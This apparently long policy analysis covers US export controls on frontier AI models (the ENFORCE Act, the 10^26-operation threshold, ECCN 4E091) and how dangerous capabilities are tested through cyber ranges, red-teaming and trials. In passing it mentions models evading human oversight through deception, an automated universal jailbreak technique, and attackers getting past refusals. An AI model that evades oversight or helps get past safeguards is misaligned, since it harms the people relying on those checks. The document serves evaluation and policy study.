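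The rule also does not cover some obvious dangers, such as a criminal gang that uses the model to hold hospitals to ransom or a civilian spy agency, because neither is military intelligence. For other government intelligence bodies, BIS refers exporters to a neighbouring rule, *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, one part of which covers only items on a separate list. In July 2024 BIS published *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), which proposed to revise the military-intelligence controls and add new ones for organisations that support foreign militaries. A companion proposal dealt with foreign security services. BIS's February 2025 text of section 744.22 still had the older definitions.

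Officials can't settle questions about a model's users from evidence about the model alone. Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the June action rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and that assessing models was CAISI's job, S&P Global reported. CAISI's testers can establish that a model writes working attacks, but to judge whether the GRU is likely to subscribe, and whether the company would notice, officials need intelligence about the GRU and an inspection of the company's account checks.

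### The ENFORCE Act's list of dangerous abilities

In May 2024, four House members from both parties introduced the *ENFORCE Act* (2024, archived online by AGORA), which would have described the danger directly. It would have amended ECRA to cover a new category, the "covered artificial intelligence system".

An AI system would have qualified if it performed at a high level on tasks that posed a serious risk to US national security and foreign policy, or if someone could foreseeably modify it to do so. The sponsors gave three examples:

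- substantially lowering the barrier for experts or non-experts to make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets;
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A system would also have qualified if officials could reasonably expect it to show such abilities, for instance because it resembled models that had unexpectedly developed them. The definition applied "even if" the developer supplied the system with technical protections against misuse.

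The flaw-finding model fits the second example much better than it fits either existing test. Nobody would need to decide whether it was essential or guess who had subscribed. The clause on safeguards would also have settled the later disagreement in the government's favour, over whether to judge Anthropic's model by its underlying abilities or by what got past its filters. But "high levels of performance", "serious risk" and "wide range" are still matters of degree. Because the definition included systems that someone could modify, it might also have covered a much weaker model that a skilled attacker could improve with further training.

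The sponsors intended this wording to be temporary. Commerce would have had to consult State, Defense and Energy, issue its own definition within 365 days of enactment, and update it as necessary. The bill required the departments to consider "technical and non-technical factors" but did not require a measurable threshold.

The bill would also have widened what Commerce could control. ECRA already covers certain activities of Americans abroad, such as work on missiles or support for foreign intelligence services. The sponsors wanted to add work on covered AI systems, so that BIS could require, for example, security checks before an American laboratory collaborated with one linked to the Chinese military. The bill would also have updated IEEPA, whose protection for informational materials excludes certain exports controlled under a 1979 act that Congress has since repealed. It would have replaced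 the reference to that act with one to ECRA.

In a fact sheet supporting the bill, the House Foreign Affairs Committee argued that BIS lacked "the clear legal authority" to control transfers of AI systems themselves, so an American company could sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a licence. BIS acted as though it already had that authority in January 2025, when it created a control-list entry for the weights of advanced models without waiting for a new statute. Still, the fact sheet shows that the bill's supporters thought the law uncertain two years before Commerce relied on existing powers against Anthropic.

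The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the ENFORCE Act by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024). FastDemocracy's *ENFORCE Act* (2024) records no later action. The bill never reached a vote of the full House and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Why neither test has a number

The Commerce Control List can use numerical thresholds because engineers can estimate how accurate a machine must be to make a particular military part. Congress wrote section 4817 to help officials choose what to control and left the technical details to them. Section 744.22 covers any item subject to the EAR, whatever its technical features.

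The likelihood of diversion is also hard to estimate. Intelligence officers hide their identities when they register, so a provider cannot reliably count how many have subscribed. It can report how many it caught, but that number depends on how thoroughly it searched.

Even with good estimates, an official would have to decide which risks are unacceptable. Suppose one model carries a 1 per cent chance of enabling an attack that does $10 billion of damage, and another a 50 per cent chance of enabling one that does $200 million. Both have an expected loss of $100 million. The official might still tolerate the second model and refuse the first, because a country can absorb a $200 million loss more easily. The official would also have to decide how much weight to give the benefit to the Toronto hospital, and how much of the harm would happen anyway with other tools.

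The law sets no percentage threshold for risk because of these difficulties, but they don't explain why it gives so little other guidance. BIS could say what evidence it weighs, or which model abilities it considers serious, without claiming to know the probability of an attack.

### Broad powers and predictable rules

Broad wording lets officials respond to threats that legislators did not foresee. BIS invoked its 2021 rule against a kind of product that did not exist when it wrote the rule. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless presents the government's case from an export lawyer's point of view. In this view, controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. A precise published limit could also let companies avoid control by keeping a model just under it.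 Writing a new list entry takes time, and a hosted model can reach customers in every country on the day it is released.

Critics can point to ECRA itself, in which Congress wanted "a clear understanding both inside and outside the United States Government" of which items are controlled. The compliance officer at the hypothetical company could not have that understanding. She can check subscribers against the agencies that BIS names and have her engineers test the model, but BIS has not published what level of capability is too high or how much risk of diversion it will accept. Four House members raised this problem in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking Commerce for its "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" and for guidance to help developers assess whether their own systems might face similar restrictions.

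In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he also argues more broadly that the United States has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. An article in War on the Rocks calls the present process opaque, unpredictable and vulnerable to "politics and personality". It proposes a statutory security review agency with emergency powers designed for AI.

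Uncertainty also gives the government leverage. Kessler told the House committee that BIS could restrict the models of a company that stayed outside the voluntary process in the June executive order, and that developers now knew this. A developer that can't tell whether it will need a licence has a strong reason to volunteer. Kessler expects the government to write more rules on model releases, but told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

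The argument for breadth is strongest when a danger is new and officials have had no time to study it. It weakens as they have more time to write down what they learn. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical parameters that concern it and publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, so that all developers would know the thresholds. The ENFORCE Act used a similar sequence, with broad wording first and regulations within a year. Either approach would have let BIS act quickly against the flaw-finding model and later given the developer's competitors a published definition to check their own models against.

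## Can training compute stand in for risk?

In January 2025, seventeen months before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, BIS added a training-compute threshold to the control list. It required a licence to export the weights of certain models if their developers had used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train them. Companies could check their models against this threshold. But training compute describes how a model was built and only roughly indicates what it can do, unlike a lathe's accuracy, which determines what the lathe can make. Export officials had previously tried numerical limits on other fast-moving technologies, including computers and encryption.

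### Computer speed and key length

In the 1990s, officials rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Engineers calculated the figure from a machine's design, without running it. Speed mattered because fast computers helped states to design nuclear weapons and break codes. In the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001), most computers' eligibility for one licence exception depended on CTP "to the exclusion of other technical parameters", except for a few parameters concerning missile technology and signal conversion.

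From 1996, US exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) without a licence to civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia. Presidents raised that limit five times between 1999 and 2002, after notifying Congress, to 190,000 MTOPS. By then, manufacturers were selling ordinary processors that exceeded the old limits, and a buyer could link cheap machines into a cluster that matched a controlled supercomputer.

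In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. The new formula counts only high-precision additions and multiplications, and gives vector processors, the kind then common in scientific supercomputers, three times the weight of others. It described the computers of concern better, but BIS still raised the limit over time, from an initial 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second) to 29 by 2018.

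Key length came closer to measuring what officials feared, which was losing the ability to read other people's messages. An eavesdropper with no better method has to try one key after another, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In the early 1990s, American companies could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys fairly freely. At the end of 1996 the government allowed 56-bit keys, of which there are 65,536 times as many, if the exporter promised to build in a way for officials to recover the keys. It dropped that condition two years later, and in 2000 it opened most of the commercial market to keys of any length.

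Code-breakers had helped force the change. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit encryption key in under three days. Banks and online shops needed stronger encryption, and foreign programmers could already supply it.

The two limits failed for different reasons. Fast computers became so cheap that no fixed speed could identify a dangerous machine. Key length remained a sound measure of how hard an encrypted message was to read, but the control achieved little once people could get strong encryption elsewhere. A limit on AI models could fail in either way.

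### From a reporting line to the control list

The threshold of 10^26 operations came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) recounts that the order was justified by the harm AI might do, such as helping people without expertise make biological weapons, but covered models based on an input, the compute used to train them. Developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report to the Commerce Department on their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations.

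President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A week earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had put the number into export law. The rule dealt mostly with chips, but it also created Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, the list entry for model weights.

BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations for two reasons. First, a lower threshold would have been ineffective because companies already stored the weights of smaller models all over the world and foreign developers offered comparable models. Second, government experts agreed that the next generation of models, at 10^26 operations, would significantly lower the barriers to activities that threaten national security. BIS cited no test results for this forecast and could hardly have done so, since it did not believe that any existing model met the entry's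 terms, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq.

The count covered all of a model's training, including fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a task), but not the work of collecting and curating the training data. Two exclusions narrowed the entry.

The first exemption was for published weights. BIS judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of none above the compute threshold. A developer could also build on a published model and keep the result private without needing a licence, as long as the extra training stayed within an allowance, which the rule's preamble sets at 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of a reference figure, whichever is higher. The Mondaq summary gives 10^25 or 10 per cent, but the preamble is BIS's own account.

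The second exclusion covered closed models weaker than the best published one, since there would be no reason to steal a model when anyone could download a better one. BIS relied on an aggregate of widely used benchmark tests to compare models. Companies could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it, with technical opinions from the Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. This entry therefore depended partly on measured capability, even though it looks like a pure compute limit.

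A model that neither exclusion covered needed a licence for every destination. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulatory text, lists 18 favoured partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, alongside the United States. By default, BIS would refuse applications for companies headquartered anywhere else. Companies from the favoured places could receive weights under a licence exception, and could store them in other countries, except Macau and those under a US arms embargo, if the data centre met strict security conditions. These included vetted staff, dedicated machines and a cap on how fast data could leave any interface that led to the weights.

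BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights made abroad on controlled hardware. If a French company had trained a model above the compute threshold in Marseille, on advanced chips subject to US rules, it could have given a copy to a German manufacturer under the exception. It would have needed an American licence to give one to an Indian manufacturer, and BIS would have started from a presumption of denial. Retraining the model on uncontrolled chips would not have released the company from the rule.

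4E091 was much less restrictive than the order that Anthropic received in two respects. First, its deemed export requirement exempted permanent employees of companies from the United States and the favoured countries, so foreign engineers at American laboratories could have kept working on their own models. Second, BIS put no new restriction on hosted access, so foreign subscribers could have continued using Fable 5 even if 4E091 had been in full force.

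The AI Diffusion Rule was never enforced. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The Commerce Department argued that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation", according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, and also complained of damage to diplomatic relations. Neither objection concerns the choice to count operations or to set the threshold at 10^26.

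The text remained in the regulations for another year and a half. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still referred to 4E091 in August 2026. So when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, the regulations contained a control on model weights that BIS had promised not to enforce. BIS released the formal rescission on 16 November 2026, in a rule mainly about remote use of chips. The rule was expected to take effect on publication three days later, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). In the rule, BIS says the framework "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). There is therefore no record of licence decisions from which to judge how the line would have worked.

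### Counting the operations

Developers usually estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's learned numbers, mostly its weights. Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text, counted each time the model processes them. For each token, the model does roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

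Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the line, while training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26, just over. The total reaches the line at about 16.7 trillion tokens, but the model doesn't change abruptly at that point. Because fine-tuning counts toward the total, the developer of the smaller run could also cross the line months later by training the finished model on another 1.7 trillion tokens.

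A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The formula should count only these active parameters, because the others add almost nothing to the arithmetic. For example, Hy4 preview, a model offered by the cloud-computing company Vultr, has 770 billion parameters but activates only 49 billion at a time. Using the total instead of the active count can move a model across the threshold, as the last two rows below show. For illustration, those rows assume that a model with these parameter counts was trained on 25 trillion tokens.

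| Model | Parameters entered | Tokens | Operations | Against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters in use | 10^12 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^25 | Below |
| All parameters in use | 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above |
| Mixture of experts, total entered by mistake | 7.7 × 10^11 | 2.5 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above |
| Mixture of experts, active parameters | 4.9 × 10^10 | 2.5 × 10^13 | 7.4 × 10^24 | Below |

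An official who used the headline size would overstate this model's training compute almost sixteenfold. For the same reason, Kimi K3's training compute can't be calculated from its 2.8 trillion parameters alone. Even with the right parameter count, the formula is approximate because it omits some of the arithmetic a model does to connect distant parts of a long text.

### What the count offers a regulator

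Developers set a compute budget before they start training, as BIS pointed out in defending its choice of a compute threshold. A government that asks for the budget can know months ahead which models will cross the threshold, whereas testers can't fully assess a model's risk until it is finished or nearly finished. Early notice matters a great deal for export control because nobody can recall weights once a copy has gone abroad.

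The count also leaves less room for argument than most facts about a model. Anthropic and the government could disagree about how serious a reported jailbreak was, but they would be unlikely to disagree by much about the number of operations in a training run, because an auditor can check it in two ways. The auditor can use the formula above, or multiply the number of chips by the speed each one sustains and the length of the run. For example, 20,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 150 days perform about 10^26 operations. If the two results are far apart, the auditor can investigate the difference.

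Checking a model's training compute is easy only for someone who can see the developer's records. Outsiders have to estimate it from what the company discloses. According to the notes to a dataset on Our World in Data, estimates rated "confident" have a margin of error of a factor of three either way, and those rated "speculative" a factor of about 31. A confident estimate of 5 × 10^25 could therefore mean anything from about 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26, a range that includes the threshold. BIS could demand records from an American company, but it would have had a harder time getting them from a foreign one that denied using American chips.

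Training compute is relevant to risk because it is related to a model's ability. BIS relied on research showing that models with the same basic design perform better when developers train them with more compute. Gupta and Reddie, who oppose compute thresholds, describe the same findings. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu and at OpenAI found that performance improves fairly predictably with scale. Other researchers reported that large models had some abilities that could not be predicted from smaller ones. That last finding gives cautious officials a reason to examine the largest training runs most closely, since unexpected abilities would be most likely there.

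A high compute threshold also exempts most developers. Gupta and Reddie object that compliance costs favour large firms, which can afford secure facilities and the work of dealing with evaluators. This objection has some force against the framework's limits on chips, but less against the threshold of 10^26 operations, because a university group or a start-up could not afford a training run anywhere near that size.

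### Where compute and danger come apart

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that pace, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later using about 1.25 × 10^25, or about 3 × 10^25 at the slow end of the range. Both figures are well below a 10^26 threshold. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so the compute needed for a particular skill, such as finding software flaws, could fall faster or slower.

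The Chinese company DeepSeek got near the frontier without approaching 10^26 operations. It reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the line. V3 was the base for DeepSeek-R1, which Gupta and Reddie cite, along with the Chinese model Hunyuan-Large, as a state-of-the-art system trained on chips that complied with US export controls. They use these cases mainly to show that limits on chips failed.

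Greater efficiency also exposed a flaw in how BIS worded 4E091. According to the preamble, 4E091 would exclude closed models that were less powerful than the best published one. But the exclusion itself covered models trained with fewer operations than someone would need to match the best published one. These two tests are equivalent only if everyone trains equally efficiently. Suppose an older closed model took 2 × 10^26 operations and a newer open-weight model outperforms it after only 5 × 10^25. The older model is weaker, so under the preamble it should be excluded. But its developer used more operations than the newer model needed, so the literal wording would still have controlled it.

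Distillation further weakens training compute as a measure of risk. A developer trains a smaller model on a stronger model's answers, which gives it some of the stronger model's ability without repeating that model's training. If a company trains a published model with 32 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of such answers, the extra training takes about 2 × 10^21 operations, which is a fifty-thousandth of 10^26 and far inside the allowance for work on published models. The smaller model's total doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger one. It might not have included the compute used to produce the answers either, if BIS had treated that as data collection. Distilled models are usually weaker overall than the models they learn from, but they could still pose a risk because an attacker may need only one skill.

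A training count also misses the computing done when someone uses the model. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and a user can run hundreds of attempts and keep the best. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 10^12 active parameters performs 2 × 10^15 operations for a thousand-token reply and a thousand times as many for a million tokens of work. The longer effort may find a software flaw that the short reply missed. Training compute is the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure how far a well-funded intelligence service would get by spending more on each problem.

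The most basic objection is that compute is not tied to any particular harm. Gupta and Reddie report that the Ukrainian military uses models with only millions of parameters on modest computers. They also describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a system to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither kind of system would come near 10^26. These examples prove that a compute threshold misses some military AI, but BIS was concerned with general-purpose models, and the examples don't prove that a threshold would pick the wrong ones. The armed forces in question could also build such narrow tools whether or not anyone exported a frontier model.

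The government had already conceded part of the objection in Executive Order 14110, which set a much lower threshold for biological models. The Treasury Department set another when it restricted American investment in Chinese AI. Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions*, a law firm's chart of those rules, lists a threshold of 10^25 operations. Thresholds can reasonably differ by purpose, but officials have to decide what harm they are worried about before they can choose one.

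Training compute also does not reflect a model's safeguards or who its customers are. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, so a compute threshold would have treated them alike. The Commerce Department treated them differently when it eased the controls on 26 June.

Gupta and Reddie also argue that because officials never defined the harm they meant to prevent, they could renegotiate the limits whenever industry or diplomacy gave them a reason to. They cite the end of the diffusion framework and the administration's December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell powerful chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. They are probably right that the lack of a defined harm made both decisions easier. Still, an administration determined to promote exports could have abandoned a capability threshold too, and with a published number, outsiders can at least see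 when the policy has changed.

### A first screen

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these limits. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look, but should not rely on it alone to decide what a developer must do. On this view, a model above the threshold should be tested before its weights leave the country, and the test would determine whether the developer needs a licence.

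This reply works well against complaints about harmless models above the threshold if exceeding it leads only to a report and a test. Developers of those models then lose some time and money. Executive Order 14110 used 10^26 in roughly this way. Under 4E091, exceeding the same number led to a presumption of denial for most of the world, so much more depended on it. A developer whose large model was good at translation and poor at everything dangerous would still have had to overcome that presumption before giving the weights to a customer in Brazil.

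The reply is weaker for dangerous models below the compute threshold, because the screen doesn't identify them. Officials could lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, and BIS had said it would consider better measures of capability as they became available. But officials raised the older limits on computers over time, as fast machines became too common to control, and the spread of capable open-weight models is a similar reason to raise a compute threshold.

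Officials could also add triggers, such as a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data or a duty to report any model distilled from one above the threshold. Each would cover more of the models that pose a risk but would make the rule harder to apply from a company's own records, and the main reason for counting operations was that those records made the rule easy to apply.

A screen's value also depends on the examination that follows. The technical opinions under 4E091 were to be based on general benchmarks. When a company applied for a licence, BIS planned to examine the customer and the security of the data centre. The rule made nobody responsible for determining whether a particular model above 10^26 operations could help to build a weapon or break into a network.

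## How are dangerous capabilities tested?

Testers check whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network by giving it tasks that resemble part of the real activity and recording how far it gets. More realistic tests cost more and take longer, so testers can repeat them less often. They can rerun a set of exam questions with little effort, but a laboratory trial with human volunteers can take months.

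Much of the public evidence comes from two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom. The US government also judges cyber capability against a classified threshold, which outsiders cannot check.

### Questions and hands-on tasks

The quickest method, which AISI describes as common, is to put hundreds of questions to a model and score the answers automatically. AISI has found that models score above PhD-level experts on questions about biology and chemistry. A high score is good evidence of a model's knowledge of the material, but weaker evidence that a person using the model could do the laboratory work, which also takes manual skill, equipment and the experience to notice when something has gone wrong.

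In a hands-on task, the model must produce a result that testers can check. AISI hides a string of characters, called a flag, in a simulated computer system, and the model succeeds if it gets through the system's defences and finds the flag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by AISI, describes 70 such tasks, which AISI uses to compare models over time. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could usually solve 18 of them. Another 25 require one to three years' experience, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. Each model gets five attempts at each task.

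Before April 2025, no model could complete any expert-level tasks. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed such tasks 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

AISI also converts success rates into a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, the figure was 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. But *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt,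 so testers know only that its limit lies beyond their hardest task.

Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive cyber skills, uses a harder set of challenges based on real systems. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The unsolved challenges leave plenty of room to measure improvement. Irregular carried out the evaluation with OpenAI, so the results are not fully independent evidence.

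### Simulated networks

Hands-on tasks mostly test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion can involve dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether a model can carry out the whole sequence, AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges.

One test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal data from a protected database, and the steps are grouped into nine milestones. The model starts with access to the network and a standard set of security tools. It then works alone until it finishes or exhausts its budget of up to 100 million tokens.

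In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also finished Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A government's finding about a model can therefore go out of date when the developer updates the model without changing its name.

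When a model fails on a range, the reason is often unclear. The model may lack a particular skill or be unable to keep to a plan over a long task. In April, for example, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office systems of the Cooling Tower range, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

By August, five publicly available models, including Kimi K3, had finished The Last Ones. AISI had been building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research and took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route for the attacker. It also has stronger security controls, including automated protection on its machines.

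AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11. An infrastructure fault cut short one further run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A newer model can therefore make the same attack faster and cheaper, as well as more likely to succeed.

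### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists attack a model in any way they think might work, often to see whether its safeguards hold. Anthropic relied on evidence from red-teaming when it defended Fable 5.

Testers can prove that a model has a weakness by finding one, but they can't prove that it has none, however many attacks fail. Suppose they spend 3,000 hours attacking a model and never get through. If each hour counts as an independent try, they can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate is below about one per 1,000 hours. Once the model is on sale, users who spend a total of 100,000 hours attacking it might still get through as many as 100 times.

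Hours are also a poor measure of effort, because testers differ in skill and their methods improve. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A model that withstood manual attacks in January might not have withstood this technique.

### A randomised trial in biology

The tests described so far examine what the model does. If officials fear that a model will let untrained people do dangerous laboratory work, a more direct test is to observe how people perform in a laboratory. In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who may use the model, so any large difference between those who use it and those who don't is probably due to the model. Such a trial also comes closest to measuring marginal risk, because the group without the model can still use ordinary sources.

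Hong and colleagues published such a trial in February 2026. They asked 153 novices to complete laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other relied on the internet. The main outcome, the share of people who completed the core tasks, was 5.2 per cent with AI and 6.6 per cent without it.

Those percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, the true effect of AI could plausibly be anywhere from a reduction of about 10 percentage points to an increase of about 7, which would double the success rate. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent.

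The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter if many people tried, and it didn't test how much a model helps a trained biologist. It also predates Mythos and the GPT-6 models. Developers may replace the tested models before a trial's results appear.

Models that outscore experts on written questions did not measurably help novices finish the work, so an official who relied only on the question scores would probably have overestimated the danger from novices.

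### How CAISI compares American and Chinese models

CAISI gives Chinese and American models the same tests. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, covered cyber skills, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematical reasoning. CAISI compared the results with those of leading American models and an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.1.

For cyber, CAISI combines results from many tasks into one score, using an approach inspired by item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method assigns a difficulty to each task and an ability to each model, choosing the numbers that best fit the record of successes and failures. In its simplest form, on CAISI's scale, the relation is:

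odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A lead of 400 points therefore multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and the stronger model's are 10 to 1, so the stronger model succeeds about 91 per cent of the time. On a harder task that the weaker model solves 1 per cent of the time, the stronger one succeeds about 9 per cent of the time.

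This method lets testers compare models that were given different tests, as long as the tests overlap. But a score based on fewer tasks is less certain. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) based the Chinese model's score on a single benchmark, the 41 browser flaws of ExploitBench, because the way the model was hosted limited what the testers could run. Most other models' scores drew on more kinds of task. If Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at attacking browsers, its overall score will be misleading.

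Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks, but the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. What the public can get from the two countries' models therefore probably differs less than the scores do.

### What ten runs can show

A model that finishes 3 of 10 attempts might have a true success rate above or below 30 per cent, just as a fair coin can land heads three times in ten. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval, which for 3 successes in 10 runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the true rate were 7 per cent, a model would finish three or more of ten attempts only about one time in forty, and at 65 per cent it would finish three or fewer about as rarely.

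| Model | Range | Finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely. If both had a 45 per cent chance of finishing each run, two sets of ten runs would still differ by three or more finishes about a quarter of the time. The later version may well be better, especially since it also finished Cooling Tower, but these ten runs don't prove it. Small gaps between different models are even weaker evidence that one is better. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, and AISI's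 later post gives 3 of 10.

Suppose BIS required a licence for any model that succeeded in at least five of ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 40 per cent would reach that threshold 37 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 60 per cent would miss it 17 per cent of the time. A developer whose model scored near the threshold could also ask for a retest in the hope of scoring below it.

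Ten runs are enough to detect very large differences. The lower end of the interval for GPT-6.2 Astra is 74 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the same network. Officials could defend a rule that separated those two models, but not one that depended on the difference between success rates of 45 and 55 per cent.

About 96 runs would narrow the interval to roughly 10 percentage points either side of a result near 50 per cent, and about 384 would narrow it to 5. AISI estimates that a full run on The Last Ones costs roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so 96 runs of that model would cost about $8,200. That is small compared with the cost of wrongly withdrawing a commercial product, although the testers would also need time to read the records.

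Running a model more times on the same range doesn't show how it would do on a different one. The interval for GPT-6.2 Astra covers only chance variation between runs on Zero Energy. Testers would need many different ranges to generalise to company networks. AISI has so few that it treats its range comparisons as weaker evidence than the results of its hands-on tasks.

### Conditions that make a model look safer

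A test can understate a model's ability if the testers don't put enough effort into elicitation, or drawing that ability out. The number of tokens the model can use makes a large difference. For its time-horizon estimates, AISI limits hands-on tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a horizon. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and an intelligence service could pay for more.

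AISI uses fairly simple software to connect a model to its tools, and better software or a person steering the model could raise the scores. AISI also made no special effort to optimise the set-up for the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and said that it had probably underestimated them slightly. This bias matters most for a decision about releasing weights, because anyone who downloads such a model can spend months improving it.

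Testing a model with its safeguards on can understate its underlying ability, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. An attacker might later get past the refusal, so AISI disables developers' cyber filters during its tests.

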